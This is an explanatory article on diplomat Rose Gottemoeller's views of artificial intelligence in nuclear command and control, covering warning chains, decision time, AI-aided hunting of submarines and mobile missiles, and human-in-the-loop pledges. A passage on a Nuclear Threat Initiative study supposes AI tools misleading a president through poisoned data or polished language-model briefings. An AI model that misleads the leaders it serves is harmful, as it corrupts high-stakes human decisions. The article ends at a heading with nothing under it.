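# Rose Gottemoeller on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

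## Rose Gottemoeller and how nuclear command works

Rose Gottemoeller (born 1953) is an American diplomat who led the US team that negotiated New START, the treaty that limited deployed American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons from 2011 until it ended in February 2026. Since 2021 she has written and spoken about how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect nuclear deterrence. Part of that subject is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces.

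Gottemoeller's study of Russian led her to work on nuclear weapons. In Stanford University's interview *Rose Gottemoeller*, she recalls that the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite alarmed the US government into supporting Russian classes in high schools, and that she took Russian at her high school in Columbus, Ohio. She majored in it at Georgetown, dropped a plan to interpret at the United Nations, and found work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, searching Soviet military journals for an analyst's book on the first strategic arms limitation agreement. According to the Center for International Security and Cooperation's biography *Rose Gottemoeller*, she was chief New START negotiator in 2009 and 2010, spent nearly five years as under secretary of state for arms control and international security, and then served as deputy secretary general of NATO from 2016 to 2019. She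 also sat on the congressional Strategic Posture Commission, which reported on US nuclear forces in 2023. She is now a senior research scholar at Stanford and a research fellow at its Hoover Institution. She teaches a course on verifying arms control treaties and meets Russian, Chinese and Indian counterparts in Track 2 talks, which bring together non-official experts from rival states.

Gottemoeller writes about AI from a negotiator's perspective, not a computer scientist's, and her direct remarks on AI inside nuclear command are few and short. In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay for the journal Foreign Affairs, she gives the subject part of one sentence, writing that technologies such as AI "transform decision-making in warfare and may increase the risks of accidental escalation". Her longer treatment, *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), is mostly about whether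 AI could help find hidden submarines and missiles. On decision-making, she raises questions there without answering them, such as whether new technologies will give leaders better information or too much of it. She also credits two other analysts, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, with suggesting that AI could improve early warning. Understanding what is at stake in these remarks requires knowing how a warning travels, and the sources for that are mostly other people.

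### One warning, from satellite to silo

Specialists separate nuclear command and control (NC2) from NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) defines NC2 as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations and NC3 as the means of exercising it. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, counts more than 100 NC3 systems in the Air Force alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 across the US military. All of these systems serve the requirement that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

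*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces a hypothetical Russian attack with intercontinental missiles through the American warning and command system. Infrared satellites would probably detect the heat of the rockets first, and ground radars would then detect the missiles separately. US practice calls for independent kinds of sensor to confirm each other, so that one faulty instrument does not produce a credible warning alone, although Hays allows that the satellite evidence might be enough to wake the president.

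People then assess the sensor data. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that software with fixed rules identifies a launch and its trajectory, and passes the result to human operators for validation. Merging data from the different sensors is also hard because, Hays writes, the software must tell real missiles from decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms caused by a cyberattack.

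If officials do not dismiss the warning, they convene a series of secure conferences. In the first, they assess the warning data; in a missile attack conference, they coordinate the response; and in the last, they oversee the transmission of orders. Each conference follows a script, and participants include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces. The process can stop early, as it did in 1979, when a training tape produced a false attack warning at NORAD, the US–Canadian air defence command. Officials held a threat assessment conference but did not escalate to a missile attack conference.

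Only the president can order a launch. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase of war plans, codes and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks from options that planners have prepared or Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said this arrangement is "not designed to debate the decision."

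The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command then turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it by several routes at once. Submarines stay submerged and listen for very-low-frequency signals, which aircraft broadcast from long trailing antennas. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and no one can complete the critical steps alone. Most US weapons also have electronic locks designed to slow the process down.

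A president who wants to retaliate before an attack damages US weapons or the command system must complete all these steps while the missiles are in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) puts the flight time at around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine near the US coast. After allowing for mechanical and administrative work, analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. The 10-minute figure is informal, and a later version of the primer attributes it to "some analysts" instead of "analysts". Hays gives a range of 15 to 30 minutes' warning for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

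"Decision time" usually means the president's share, the minutes between a credible warning and the last moment a leader can still act on it.

### Silos, submarines and the pressure to fire early

A leader warned of an attack has three broad choices. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Gottemoeller and Hays both use "launch under attack" to mean firing once warheads have begun to detonate, though other writers use it for launch on warning. The third choice is to ride out the attack and then retaliate. Hays notes that the United States is deliberately unclear about which it would choose.

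Silo-based missiles push towards the early choices because they cannot move and the adversary knows where they are, so they could be destroyed before launch. In *The Standstill Conundrum* Gottemoeller describes how the United States and Russia have built deterrence on that vulnerability. Both keep their land-based missiles on high alert, so each expects the other to fire back as the first warheads explode, and neither can expect to carry out a disarming strike without retaliation. This also creates a "use-or-lose" dynamic, in which a country that delays could lose the missiles it is deciding whether to launch.

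Hidden forces reduce this pressure. Gottemoeller calls submarines a kind of insurance policy, since they could retaliate whatever happened to the silos, so a president who trusts them can doubt a warning, ask for another look, or even wait for an impact. Russia and China rely more on mobile missiles, some of which can hide in forest, and she points out that commanders can communicate with these more easily than with a submarine in deep water. Bombers also help because a president can call them back, which is impossible with a missile. She admits that she is simplifying, since US submarine missiles are accurate enough to take part in a first strike too.

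Since 2021 she has worried that AI-assisted sensors will eventually find these hidden forces. The link from this worry to NC3 comes from Horowitz (2026), not from Gottemoeller. He argues that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation. He presents this as how things look early in the technology's history, and there is no case yet to test it on. If he is right, a state that feared for its submarines would have a new reason to automate its command system.

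### The false alarm of 1983

The standard example of a person doubting a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later attributed the false alarms to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

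The episode did not involve AI in the modern sense, and one officer's good judgement is little evidence of how often others would match it. But it does show that his doubt came from outside the satellite system, from his sense of what a real attack would look like. Lin (2025) makes a similar point in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* about training tapes like the one of 1979. In his view, AI cannot fix that problem, because only someone with information from outside the command system could know that the attack on the screen was an exercise.

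The opposite failing is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress.

### Where AI could enter

Automated launch would mean that a machine fires, or orders others to fire, without a person choosing to. It has a few advocates. A briefing paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) cites "America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever", a 2024 article by the analysts Lowther and McGiffen. US officers make different proposals in public, mostly about the steps before and after the president's choice.

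AI could merge sensor data and distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, which was mistaken for missiles in 1983. NORAD already has a tool of this kind, Pathfinder. According to Mishra and Reiner, it takes data previously held in separate systems, from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, and combines it into one picture.

AI could also route the launch order. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants software to find the fastest and most secure path from the president to the crews when some channels may be compromised. He said a human operator could not work that out. On the same panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force discussed using AI to predict maintenance needs and track cybersecurity trends.

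Decision support, in the middle, is the contested part. Hays imagines tools that model how an adversary might react to a US move and suggest options that advisers had missed. Participants in the Federation's workshop considered planning, targeting and decision support to be among the higher-risk uses, and saw AI as most dangerous where stakes are high, reliable data are scarce and people have little chance to check the output.

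Lin has turned such concerns into a checklist of six conditions that make AI safer to use, including low stakes, time for a person to review the output, and a way to limit the damage if it fails. As a rough first attempt, he applies it to the five functions of nuclear command. Force management, which includes maintenance, meets all six. Situation monitoring, which includes early warning, gets a mixed result because the stakes are high, but Lin thinks people have time to review the results and can usually compare them with the facts. Decision-making fails five, and Lin answers "Yes, but" on the sixth, which is whether the commercial world does something similar.

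Hays thinks AI could give a president more time, since clearer warning data would leave room for longer conferences with more people. Some workshop participants feared that fast analysis would instead encourage fast decisions. Lin doubts the gains would be large, because physics constrains warning and attack assessment. Since AI cannot slow a missile, it can only save some of the minutes that people and computers spend on processing.

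The clearest time saving that a US commander has described is in planning, not warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that he would like to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. That would help in a slow crisis, but with missiles already in the air the president would mostly be choosing among existing options. Lin's article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also lists operational planning, along with predictive maintenance, as an area where AI can make the nuclear enterprise more efficient.

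### What the United States is known to be doing

US officials have become more open about their intentions for AI. Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention it directly. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of adopting machine learning into "the nuclear systems architecture". He also promised to keep a human "in the loop". Several nuclear states have endorsed some version of this formula since 2022. Congress had already declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision.

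Accounts of how AI is used in NC3 today conflict. The Federation's February 2025 workshop of 30 government and outside specialists concluded that AI was already part of early warning and signals processing. Seven months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear state even intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The accounts probably differ partly because the workshop counted older, rule-based software as AI, while Shanahan seems to have newer methods in mind. But his claim is still hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which he quotes in the same article.

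Public reporting in mid-2025 did not make clear whether generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, had any role in NC3. Workshop participants knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals to add AI, and thought much of the existing equipment was too old to run it. The Pentagon was replacing many parts of the NC3 architecture in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. In November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) still described early warning as semi-automated and called how to integrate AI an increasingly relevant question.

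Shanahan is more concerned about systems outside that architecture. Intelligence analysts and conventional forces are adopting AI faster than the nuclear commands, and their reports reach the same leaders. Even if humans carried out every formal step of a launch decision, the president might not know that AI had shaped the information behind it.

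## 2021–2022: AI that could find hidden nuclear forces

Gottemoeller's longest argument about AI also concerns systems outside nuclear command. In *The Standstill Conundrum* she predicts that better sensors, and software to interpret their data, will let nuclear states find each other's mobile missiles and perhaps their submarines. No nuclear state could then be sure of retaliating, a situation she calls the standstill conundrum.

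### From sensors to "transparency parity"

Gottemoeller started from the growing number of commercial imaging satellites in low orbit. They pass over the same spot several times a day and, with infrared and other sensors, can see in darkness and through cloud. Networks of such sensors produce so much data that decision-makers need AI tools to use it. AI can search the images quickly and locate missile launchers. Gottemoeller thought this had begun to make Russian and Chinese mobile missiles harder to hide. She did not expect real-time tracking immediately, but she thought the necessary imaging and analytic tools were already available.

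Gottemoeller is less sure about submarines, and she puts this half of her argument as a question. She had tended to doubt that any rival could make the seas "transparent", but quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to measure extremely faint signals, made her wonder. Her argument about submarines therefore depends heavily on a technology other than AI.

Gottemoeller credits four analysts who had already written that hidden nuclear forces were becoming easier to find. She believes her own contribution is about timing: she expects the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to lose the protection of concealment at about the same time, 20 or 25 years after she wrote, in the 2040s. She calls this "transparency parity". All five, she reasons, will compete for the same sensors and AI tools, and none will stay ahead for long, although she expects "risky asymmetries" before parity.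 She gives no calculation for the date, and her forecast depends on five very unequal states keeping pace with each other.

Submarines and mobile missiles would then face the same use-or-lose pressure as silos, and all of them would have to stay on high alert.

### The effect on decision time

Gottemoeller does not discuss how many minutes a leader would have to decide, but her argument has implications for that time. Trust in the submarines allows a president to wait out a doubtful warning. If they are as exposed as the silos, the president could lose everything by waiting, so the decision has to fit within the flight time of the incoming missiles. AI in the other side's intelligence agencies could shorten decision time in this way even if there were no AI inside NC3.

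Other writers come closer to making this connection. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the journal that published Gottemoeller's essay, suggests that states might adopt launch on warning for newly vulnerable weapons, or authorise field commanders in advance to use them. It also cites research showing that people under intense time pressure make worse decisions and rely more on mental shortcuts. But it says only that AI-enabled surveillance, combined with autonomous weapons and very fast munitions, could put hidden forces at "some additional risk".

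The inference also has a gap. A state that can find a submarine cannot necessarily sink it, and a state that feared exposure might spend money on better hiding places before changing its launch policy. On the other hand, an attack on submarines at sea might not involve missiles, in which case early-warning satellites would not detect it.

### Better informed or overloaded?

Gottemoeller is deliberately undecided about AI's direct effect on warning and decisions. She cites an article by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, published earlier in 2021, that rejects the "defeatist view" of AI as purely destabilising. Cox and Williams argue that armed forces will use AI whatever anyone thinks of it, so they should put it to good use. Besides early warning, they suggest using it to improve decision-making tools and to make military planning and wargames less biased.

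She gives as much weight to a review of other experts' writing, which Brad Roberts led at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and released in early 2021. Roberts found that every hypothesis about the disruptive effects of new technologies had produced a counter-hypothesis. Some experts thought the technologies made a pre-emptive strike more attractive, while others thought they made its success less certain. In crises, some feared that states would take more risks if they could act covertly, while others thought the technologies would reinforce mutual vulnerability and so encourage caution. The review did not cover Russian or Chinese writing, which Gottemoeller had urged Roberts to add.

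Besides her question about too much information, Gottemoeller asks whether autonomous systems will threaten the human role in managing a conflict, and whether the technologies will speed up nuclear escalation or slow it down. She writes that nobody yet knows whether the result will be instability or a new kind of stability.

### Hunting mobile launchers

Gottemoeller raises several objections to her own thesis. Even with good sensors, she writes, an attacker would find it "extraordinarily difficult, some would say impossible" to keep its weapons aimed at a large number of moving launchers. Defenders could use cyber and quantum technologies to improve concealment and decoys. An attacker would also have to get dispersed forces to fire at exactly the right moment while the other side disrupted its communications. She replies that planners have never known how real the threat of a disarming strike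 was, but have prepared for one for almost 70 years. On this view, states could change their behavior out of fear of exposure long before all their forces can be found.

Later research on mobile launchers supports part of her case. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they have over land only about 30% of the time. Using hourly weather data for 2021, they calculated that a satellite network could have seen two US submarine bases and two bomber bases simultaneously for less than 1% of the year. Radar works at night and through cloud but used to be very expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build and could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40%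 of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers far less ground, but Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

They are more doubtful about the analysis. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite image, an analyst could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Less perfect disguises can still cause many false alarms. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 300,000 similar lorries, and software wrongly flags one lorry in a thousand. The attacker then has 300 false targets as well as the 100 real ones.

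Fetter and Sankaran also describe a US Air Force experiment with target-recognition software that worked well under ideal conditions but failed when the viewing angle changed. It was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. That result dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved since. A more lasting problem is that countries may not show their full range of disguises and jamming in peacetime, so nobody can train software on what they hold back. An attacker also can't rehearse a first strike against the real target.

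Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 was a partial test. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's pre-war force, after years of intelligence work that included smuggling drones into the country. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles, and later waves only tens. Losing that many launchers is serious for a conventional force, but by the same figures two-thirds of them survived, which would be a catastrophic failure for an attacker facing a nuclear power.

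CSIS also modelled a US strike on China. It estimated that if US surveillance keeps improving, a strike in the 2030s would leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads, even with Chinese mobile missiles on high alert. The estimate depends on assumed chances of detection. CSIS still considers such an attack very difficult, partly because the United States would have to hold back much of its arsenal to deter Russia.

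AI would help most by narrowing the search. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this a pattern-recognition problem well suited to AI. The United States probably collects more imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China's public parades of its launchers provide pictures for training. But defenders also have good, cheap countermeasures. They can hang netting over roads, build decoys or make the launchers drive faster, all of which increase the area or the number of objects an attacker must cover.

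### Hunting submarines

The evidence on submarines supports Gottemoeller's forecast much less. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies listen for sound. Winter-Levy notes that modern submarines are quiet and the oceans are getting noisier. Satellites could in principle look for the waves a submarine makes at the surface. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect if the operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, would leave no detectable waves.

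In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies in this debate, including the quantum sensors that had changed Gottemoeller's mind. He concluded that the only one to improve detection is the use of AI to process signals from passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. He judges the improvement to be evolutionary, and a threat to missile submarines to be "highly unlikely" in the coming decades, a period that includes Gottemoeller's target date. Stefanick (2025) goes further and expects that, over an extended time, new undersea sensors and autonomous vehicles will protect these submarines more than they threaten them.

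Others disagree with Sanchez. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that countering detection might become impossible. Militarnyi's *Submarine Survival Could Drop to 5%* covers a Chinese team's work on AI for tracking submarines but treats the capability as unconfirmed. Horowitz (2026), in testimony on China's undersea programmes, calls his conclusions tentative because so little information is public. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* poses a more serious challenge. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, so that a country with a lead in AI could afford a huge network of sensors and weapons. This forecast is as much about manufacturing as detection, and studies of today's sensors cannot rule it out.

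Neither side in this dispute gives much support to the idea of parity. CSIS estimates that China's missile submarines are two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian ones, and attributes China's vulnerability mainly to its own choices about what to build. AI Frontiers expects the leader in AI to pull away from everyone else. The "risky asymmetries" that Gottemoeller treats as transitional could therefore last a long time. Winter-Levy adds that they could be hard to see. Rivals will notice a navy covering the ocean floor with sensors, but they might not notice an intelligence agency getting much better at reading data it already collects, and so would have no reason to respond.

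### Would equal exposure be stable?

Gottemoeller suggests that parity might be stabilising if it did arrive, because extra missiles would be exposed as soon as a country deployed them, leaving little reason to build more. For example, CSIS estimates from a model of Chinese silos that even if China fills its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade, only two or three would survive an American strike.

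But strategic stability also requires that no state has a strong reason to fire first, and equal exposure seems to give states more reason to do so. If two countries could each destroy the other's forces, both would gain by striking early in a crisis. Gottemoeller recognises this danger elsewhere in the essay, where she writes that losing secure retaliatory forces could create "dangerous escalatory pressures". She does not explain how the calming effect on arms races would outweigh it.

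### Three paths for negotiation

She considers two military remedies. States could invest to keep their retaliatory forces viable, or build active defences and electronic countermeasures to protect them. She supports looking at both but doubts that defences can be completely effective, so she also proposes three paths for negotiation.

One measure is an agreement to treat second-strike forces as a sanctuary. Nuclear states would declare that they will not target these forces, setting a norm for other measures to build on. Such a declaration is easy to make but hard to check, since no inspector can see another country's target list.

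Gottemoeller also proposes making states more predictable to each other. They could exchange information about their retaliatory forces, discuss how to help those forces survive, and set up better secure links through which leaders could talk in real time. Of her 2021 proposals, the links bear most directly on decision time, because a leader with a doubtful warning could ask the other side about it, though the leader might not believe the answer. She also suggests extending an old arms control rule to the new networks of sensors. Under that rule, states do not interfere with the satellites that others use to verify treaties. Extending it would help verification, but it would also protect the sensors that expose mobile missiles. Lalwani lists attacks on satellites among the ways a country could hide its launchers in a crisis, so a state that depends on mobile launchers might not want to give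 up that option.

Gottemoeller's remaining path is to limit technologies and weapons. She admits that the history of technology control is "not encouraging" and that counting hardware, as earlier treaties did, will not be enough when the important advances are in software. She still thinks some verifiable limits could make a sanctuary promise more believable, and she wants to keep limits on the nuclear weapons themselves.

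### New technology ahead of more warheads

Gottemoeller applied the same analysis to American spending in a 2022 Foreign Affairs article, *The Case Against a New Arms Race*. She argued that states may soon be able to track and target nuclear missiles, and that innovations such as drone swarms will increasingly define war. She thought building more nuclear weapons would distract the United States from mastering these technologies. She wanted Washington to modernise its existing forces as planned and focus mainly on new military technology.

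She took this advice to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 20 September 2022. In her written statement, *Testimony on United States Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (Gottemoeller, 2022), she warned that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and could open "a dangerous gap in military capabilities". She told the senators she was confident the United States could answer a Chinese nuclear build-up, but was more worried about being "left in the dust" in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, disagreed about warheads. He thought New START's limit of 1,550 was too low to deter Russia and China together.

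This advice is in some tension with her 2021 essay, because a race in sensors and AI would expose everyone's forces. She answers in the essay that a country that dropped out of the race would be the only one exposed.

The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *United States Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (2025), also includes remarks on nuclear command that are not in her prepared statement. One senator asked how hypersonic weapons had changed the 30 minutes a president supposedly has to respond to an attack. She gave no new figure, but said that ballistic missiles had always been hypersonic and that the new element was manoeuvrability. She called for a more resilient nuclear command system and more exercises in using it.

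Senator Gary Peters then raised AI directly. He feared that, as machines sped up warfare, AI in Russian or North Korean systems could cause a catastrophic miscalculation. Madelyn Creedon, a former Pentagon and nuclear security official, replied that people must remain in the loop for nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller agreed about "never having the absence of a man in the loop" in nuclear decision-making. She wanted to discuss norms on this with Russia and China, though she accepted that nobody could monitor and verify them like an arms control treaty. She did not explain what the person in the loop would have to do. She also said the area should be "immune to attack", which fits protecting command systems better than keeping humans in control, so she may have had both in mind.

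In their joint written statement, Miller and another witness, Eric Edelman, had warned that some governments might see AI as an antidote to shrinking warning times. They wrote that it was "highly inadvisable" to trust computers with the decision to launch. Gottemoeller did not link AI to short warning times at the hearing.

Peters asked whether nuclear treaties should cover the issue. Gottemoeller preferred separate documents, with treaties to limit weapons and agreements to set out principles, and said that one of these "must clearly address this kind of issue". Creedon thought the issue would suit a much larger international agreement.

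## 2022–2025: The pledge to keep a person in the loop

Five weeks after that hearing, the Biden administration made the principle official policy in its Nuclear Posture Review. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Six other nuclear states have made similar promises, but they differ in how much of the process a person has to control.

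The American sentence came from the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In 2021 the commission urged the US government to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he proposed such a statement in mid-2021 and that Defense Department officials found it strange. He thinks the sentence slipped into the review almost because its drafters had more important issues to deal with.

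In the same interview Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, remembers Britain and France following the American lead, but the dates in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* show that both committed themselves before the review came out. Britain did so alone in June 2022, and in August all three governments submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

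China followed two years later, in November 2024, when President Biden met President Xi Jinping and both governments reported that the leaders wanted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi counts it as a win "when you get the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting", but he would not call it an agreement. The wording of the two readouts also differed slightly. In the Chinese account, which Lin quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the leaders support human control "instead of AI".

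The main statements, most of which the Arms Control Association collected in July 2026, are as follows.

| Who | When and where | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022, paper for the NPT conference | "human control and involvement" in actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
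| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| United States and China | November 2024, Biden–Xi meeting | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China | November 2025, arms control white paper | humans "take the ultimate responsibility", with relevant weapons "under human control" |
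| India | February 2026, Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Russia | 2026, report to the NPT conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
| Pakistan | Undated reply to a UN resolution | supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

The list contains no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

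### What the promises cover

The American, British and French wording is the broadest because it includes the word "informing". A president's decision depends on early warning and intelligence, so a promise about everything critical to informing it should also cover the people who assess the sensor data. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. Congress's declaration in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 covers a later step, the "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", but not the information behind an order.

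In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the pledge in its report to the NPT conference. It kept "informing and executing" but left out "all actions critical to". This may just be shortening, but the missing words had extended the promise to each important step.

Even the broad version is ambiguous. Lin points out that "the loop" clearly includes the decision to launch, but may or may not include assessing a warning or recommending targets. Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined a human as in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop a weapon that otherwise acts by itself. These definitions suit drones and air defences, but don't specify what a person has to do when software is assessing a warning for a president.

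McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the pledge as a ban on AI in nuclear command, as some people do. He expects AI throughout NC3 and thinks it will greatly benefit early warning. His firm limit is that a human makes the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Once a nuclear war has begun, he is sure that leaders would delegate decisions, and he thinks AI might make some of them. This view is hard to reconcile with the 2022 sentence, which applies in "all cases" and covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons.

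Vaddi raises a related problem. A president might approve one option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and strike the targets without further approval. A person would have made the decision but would not have chosen what each weapon hit. No American nuclear weapon works this way today, but Vaddi can imagine policymakers seeing benefits in it 30 years from now.

Russia opposes treaty wording that would make the promise more demanding. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint, but opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. It rejected "explainability" and "reliability" for the same reason. Lin thinks phrases like "meaningful human control" are more reassuring than "in the loop", even without a strict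 definition, because they draw attention to what the human is supposed to do. Pakistan already uses the phrase.

### Gottemoeller's answer in December 2025

Gottemoeller returned to the subject on 10 December 2025, at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on an "Arms Race 2.0". Her written statement, *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an “Arms Race 2.0”* (Gottemoeller, 2025), deals with China's build-up and the end of New START and does not mention AI, but a senator brought it up. The Indian news agency IANS reported the exchange in *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks*, published in The Morung Express.

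Senator Dave McCormick described AI's growing role in surveillance, "threat detection and decision support processing". He suggested that it could both help and harm global stability.

Marshall Billingslea, formerly President Trump's arms control envoy, replied that China was "moving to a launch-on-warning posture". He said this created "sort of a hair trigger kind of environment", in which AI outside full human control "could cause real problems". Leaders who plan to launch on warning have very little time to find out whether a machine has made a mistake.

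Gottemoeller answered that Biden and Xi had agreed that "there should always be a person in the loop" for decisions in nuclear command and control. She called this "an important step forward" and said the next task was to "flesh out exactly what that means", which she expected to be technically difficult.

Her summary goes further than the leaders' statement, which does not contain the phrase "in the loop" and concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. Decisions in command and control could also include judging whether a warning is real. She may just have been speaking loosely, but diplomats would have to settle differences like this one.

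In 2022 Gottemoeller wanted to discuss a norm with Russia and China. By 2025 China had made a statement, and she wanted to know what it required. She also saw a chance for talks, since Xi had agreed to meet Trump twice in 2026 and China's door seemed "to be beginning to crack open". IANS does not report her explaining why the matter was technically difficult, but other specialists have given several reasons.

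### In the loop but not in control

One reason is that the person may see only what a machine has already selected. Lin imagines a command chain with no people in it until the end. Software takes in data from satellites and radars, assesses it and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader then decides, so the state has kept its promise, but he has no other information to judge the recommendation by.

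The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research organisation, started from a similar worry. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology, including Lin but not Gottemoeller. They concluded that keeping a human in the loop is only a first step, because new technologies can make the information that person receives less reliable. Several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information". An adversary might corrupt the data a system learns from, or send a leader faked audio of a trusted adviser.

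One interviewee thought that language models could mislead a president even without an adversary's involvement, simply by writing well. A detailed, polished briefing looks like the work of many people, so a president might assume that the staff had already applied their judgement to it. The president might also never have rehearsed the decision, and so have little sense of what was missing. The study collects opinions and doesn't estimate how likely this is, but the conditions for it are developing. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data.

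Automation bias is another reason. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security cited the Patriot, a highly automated American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Operators were in the loop but did not understand how the system would behave in an unfamiliar situation, and Scharre argues that the machine was really in control. He sees the same pattern when drivers trust a self-driving car because it handles most roads well, and it then hits a parked lorry.

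These cases show that trained people can trust automation too much, but not how often it happens or whether officers who handle nuclear warnings would be more sceptical than a Patriot crew. Scharre's more worrying point is that peacetime experience may not help answer these questions. Nobody has data from a nuclear war on which to train a system, so it could perform well for years, earn its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. AI has become much better at unfamiliar problems since he said this in January 2025, but there are still no such data.

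Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, warns that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of "not only key decisions, but the plans that support them". Lin says officers who use AI to select targets in advance can check each suggestion, but those who use it during an attack may have time only to accept the result or ignore it.

A state can give its leaders more time without changing any software. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would not need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether to scrap them. The standstill conundrum would give leaders less time by putting submarines under the same pressure as silos.

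### A false alarm in numbers

A simple calculation shows why the source of a second opinion matters. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system.

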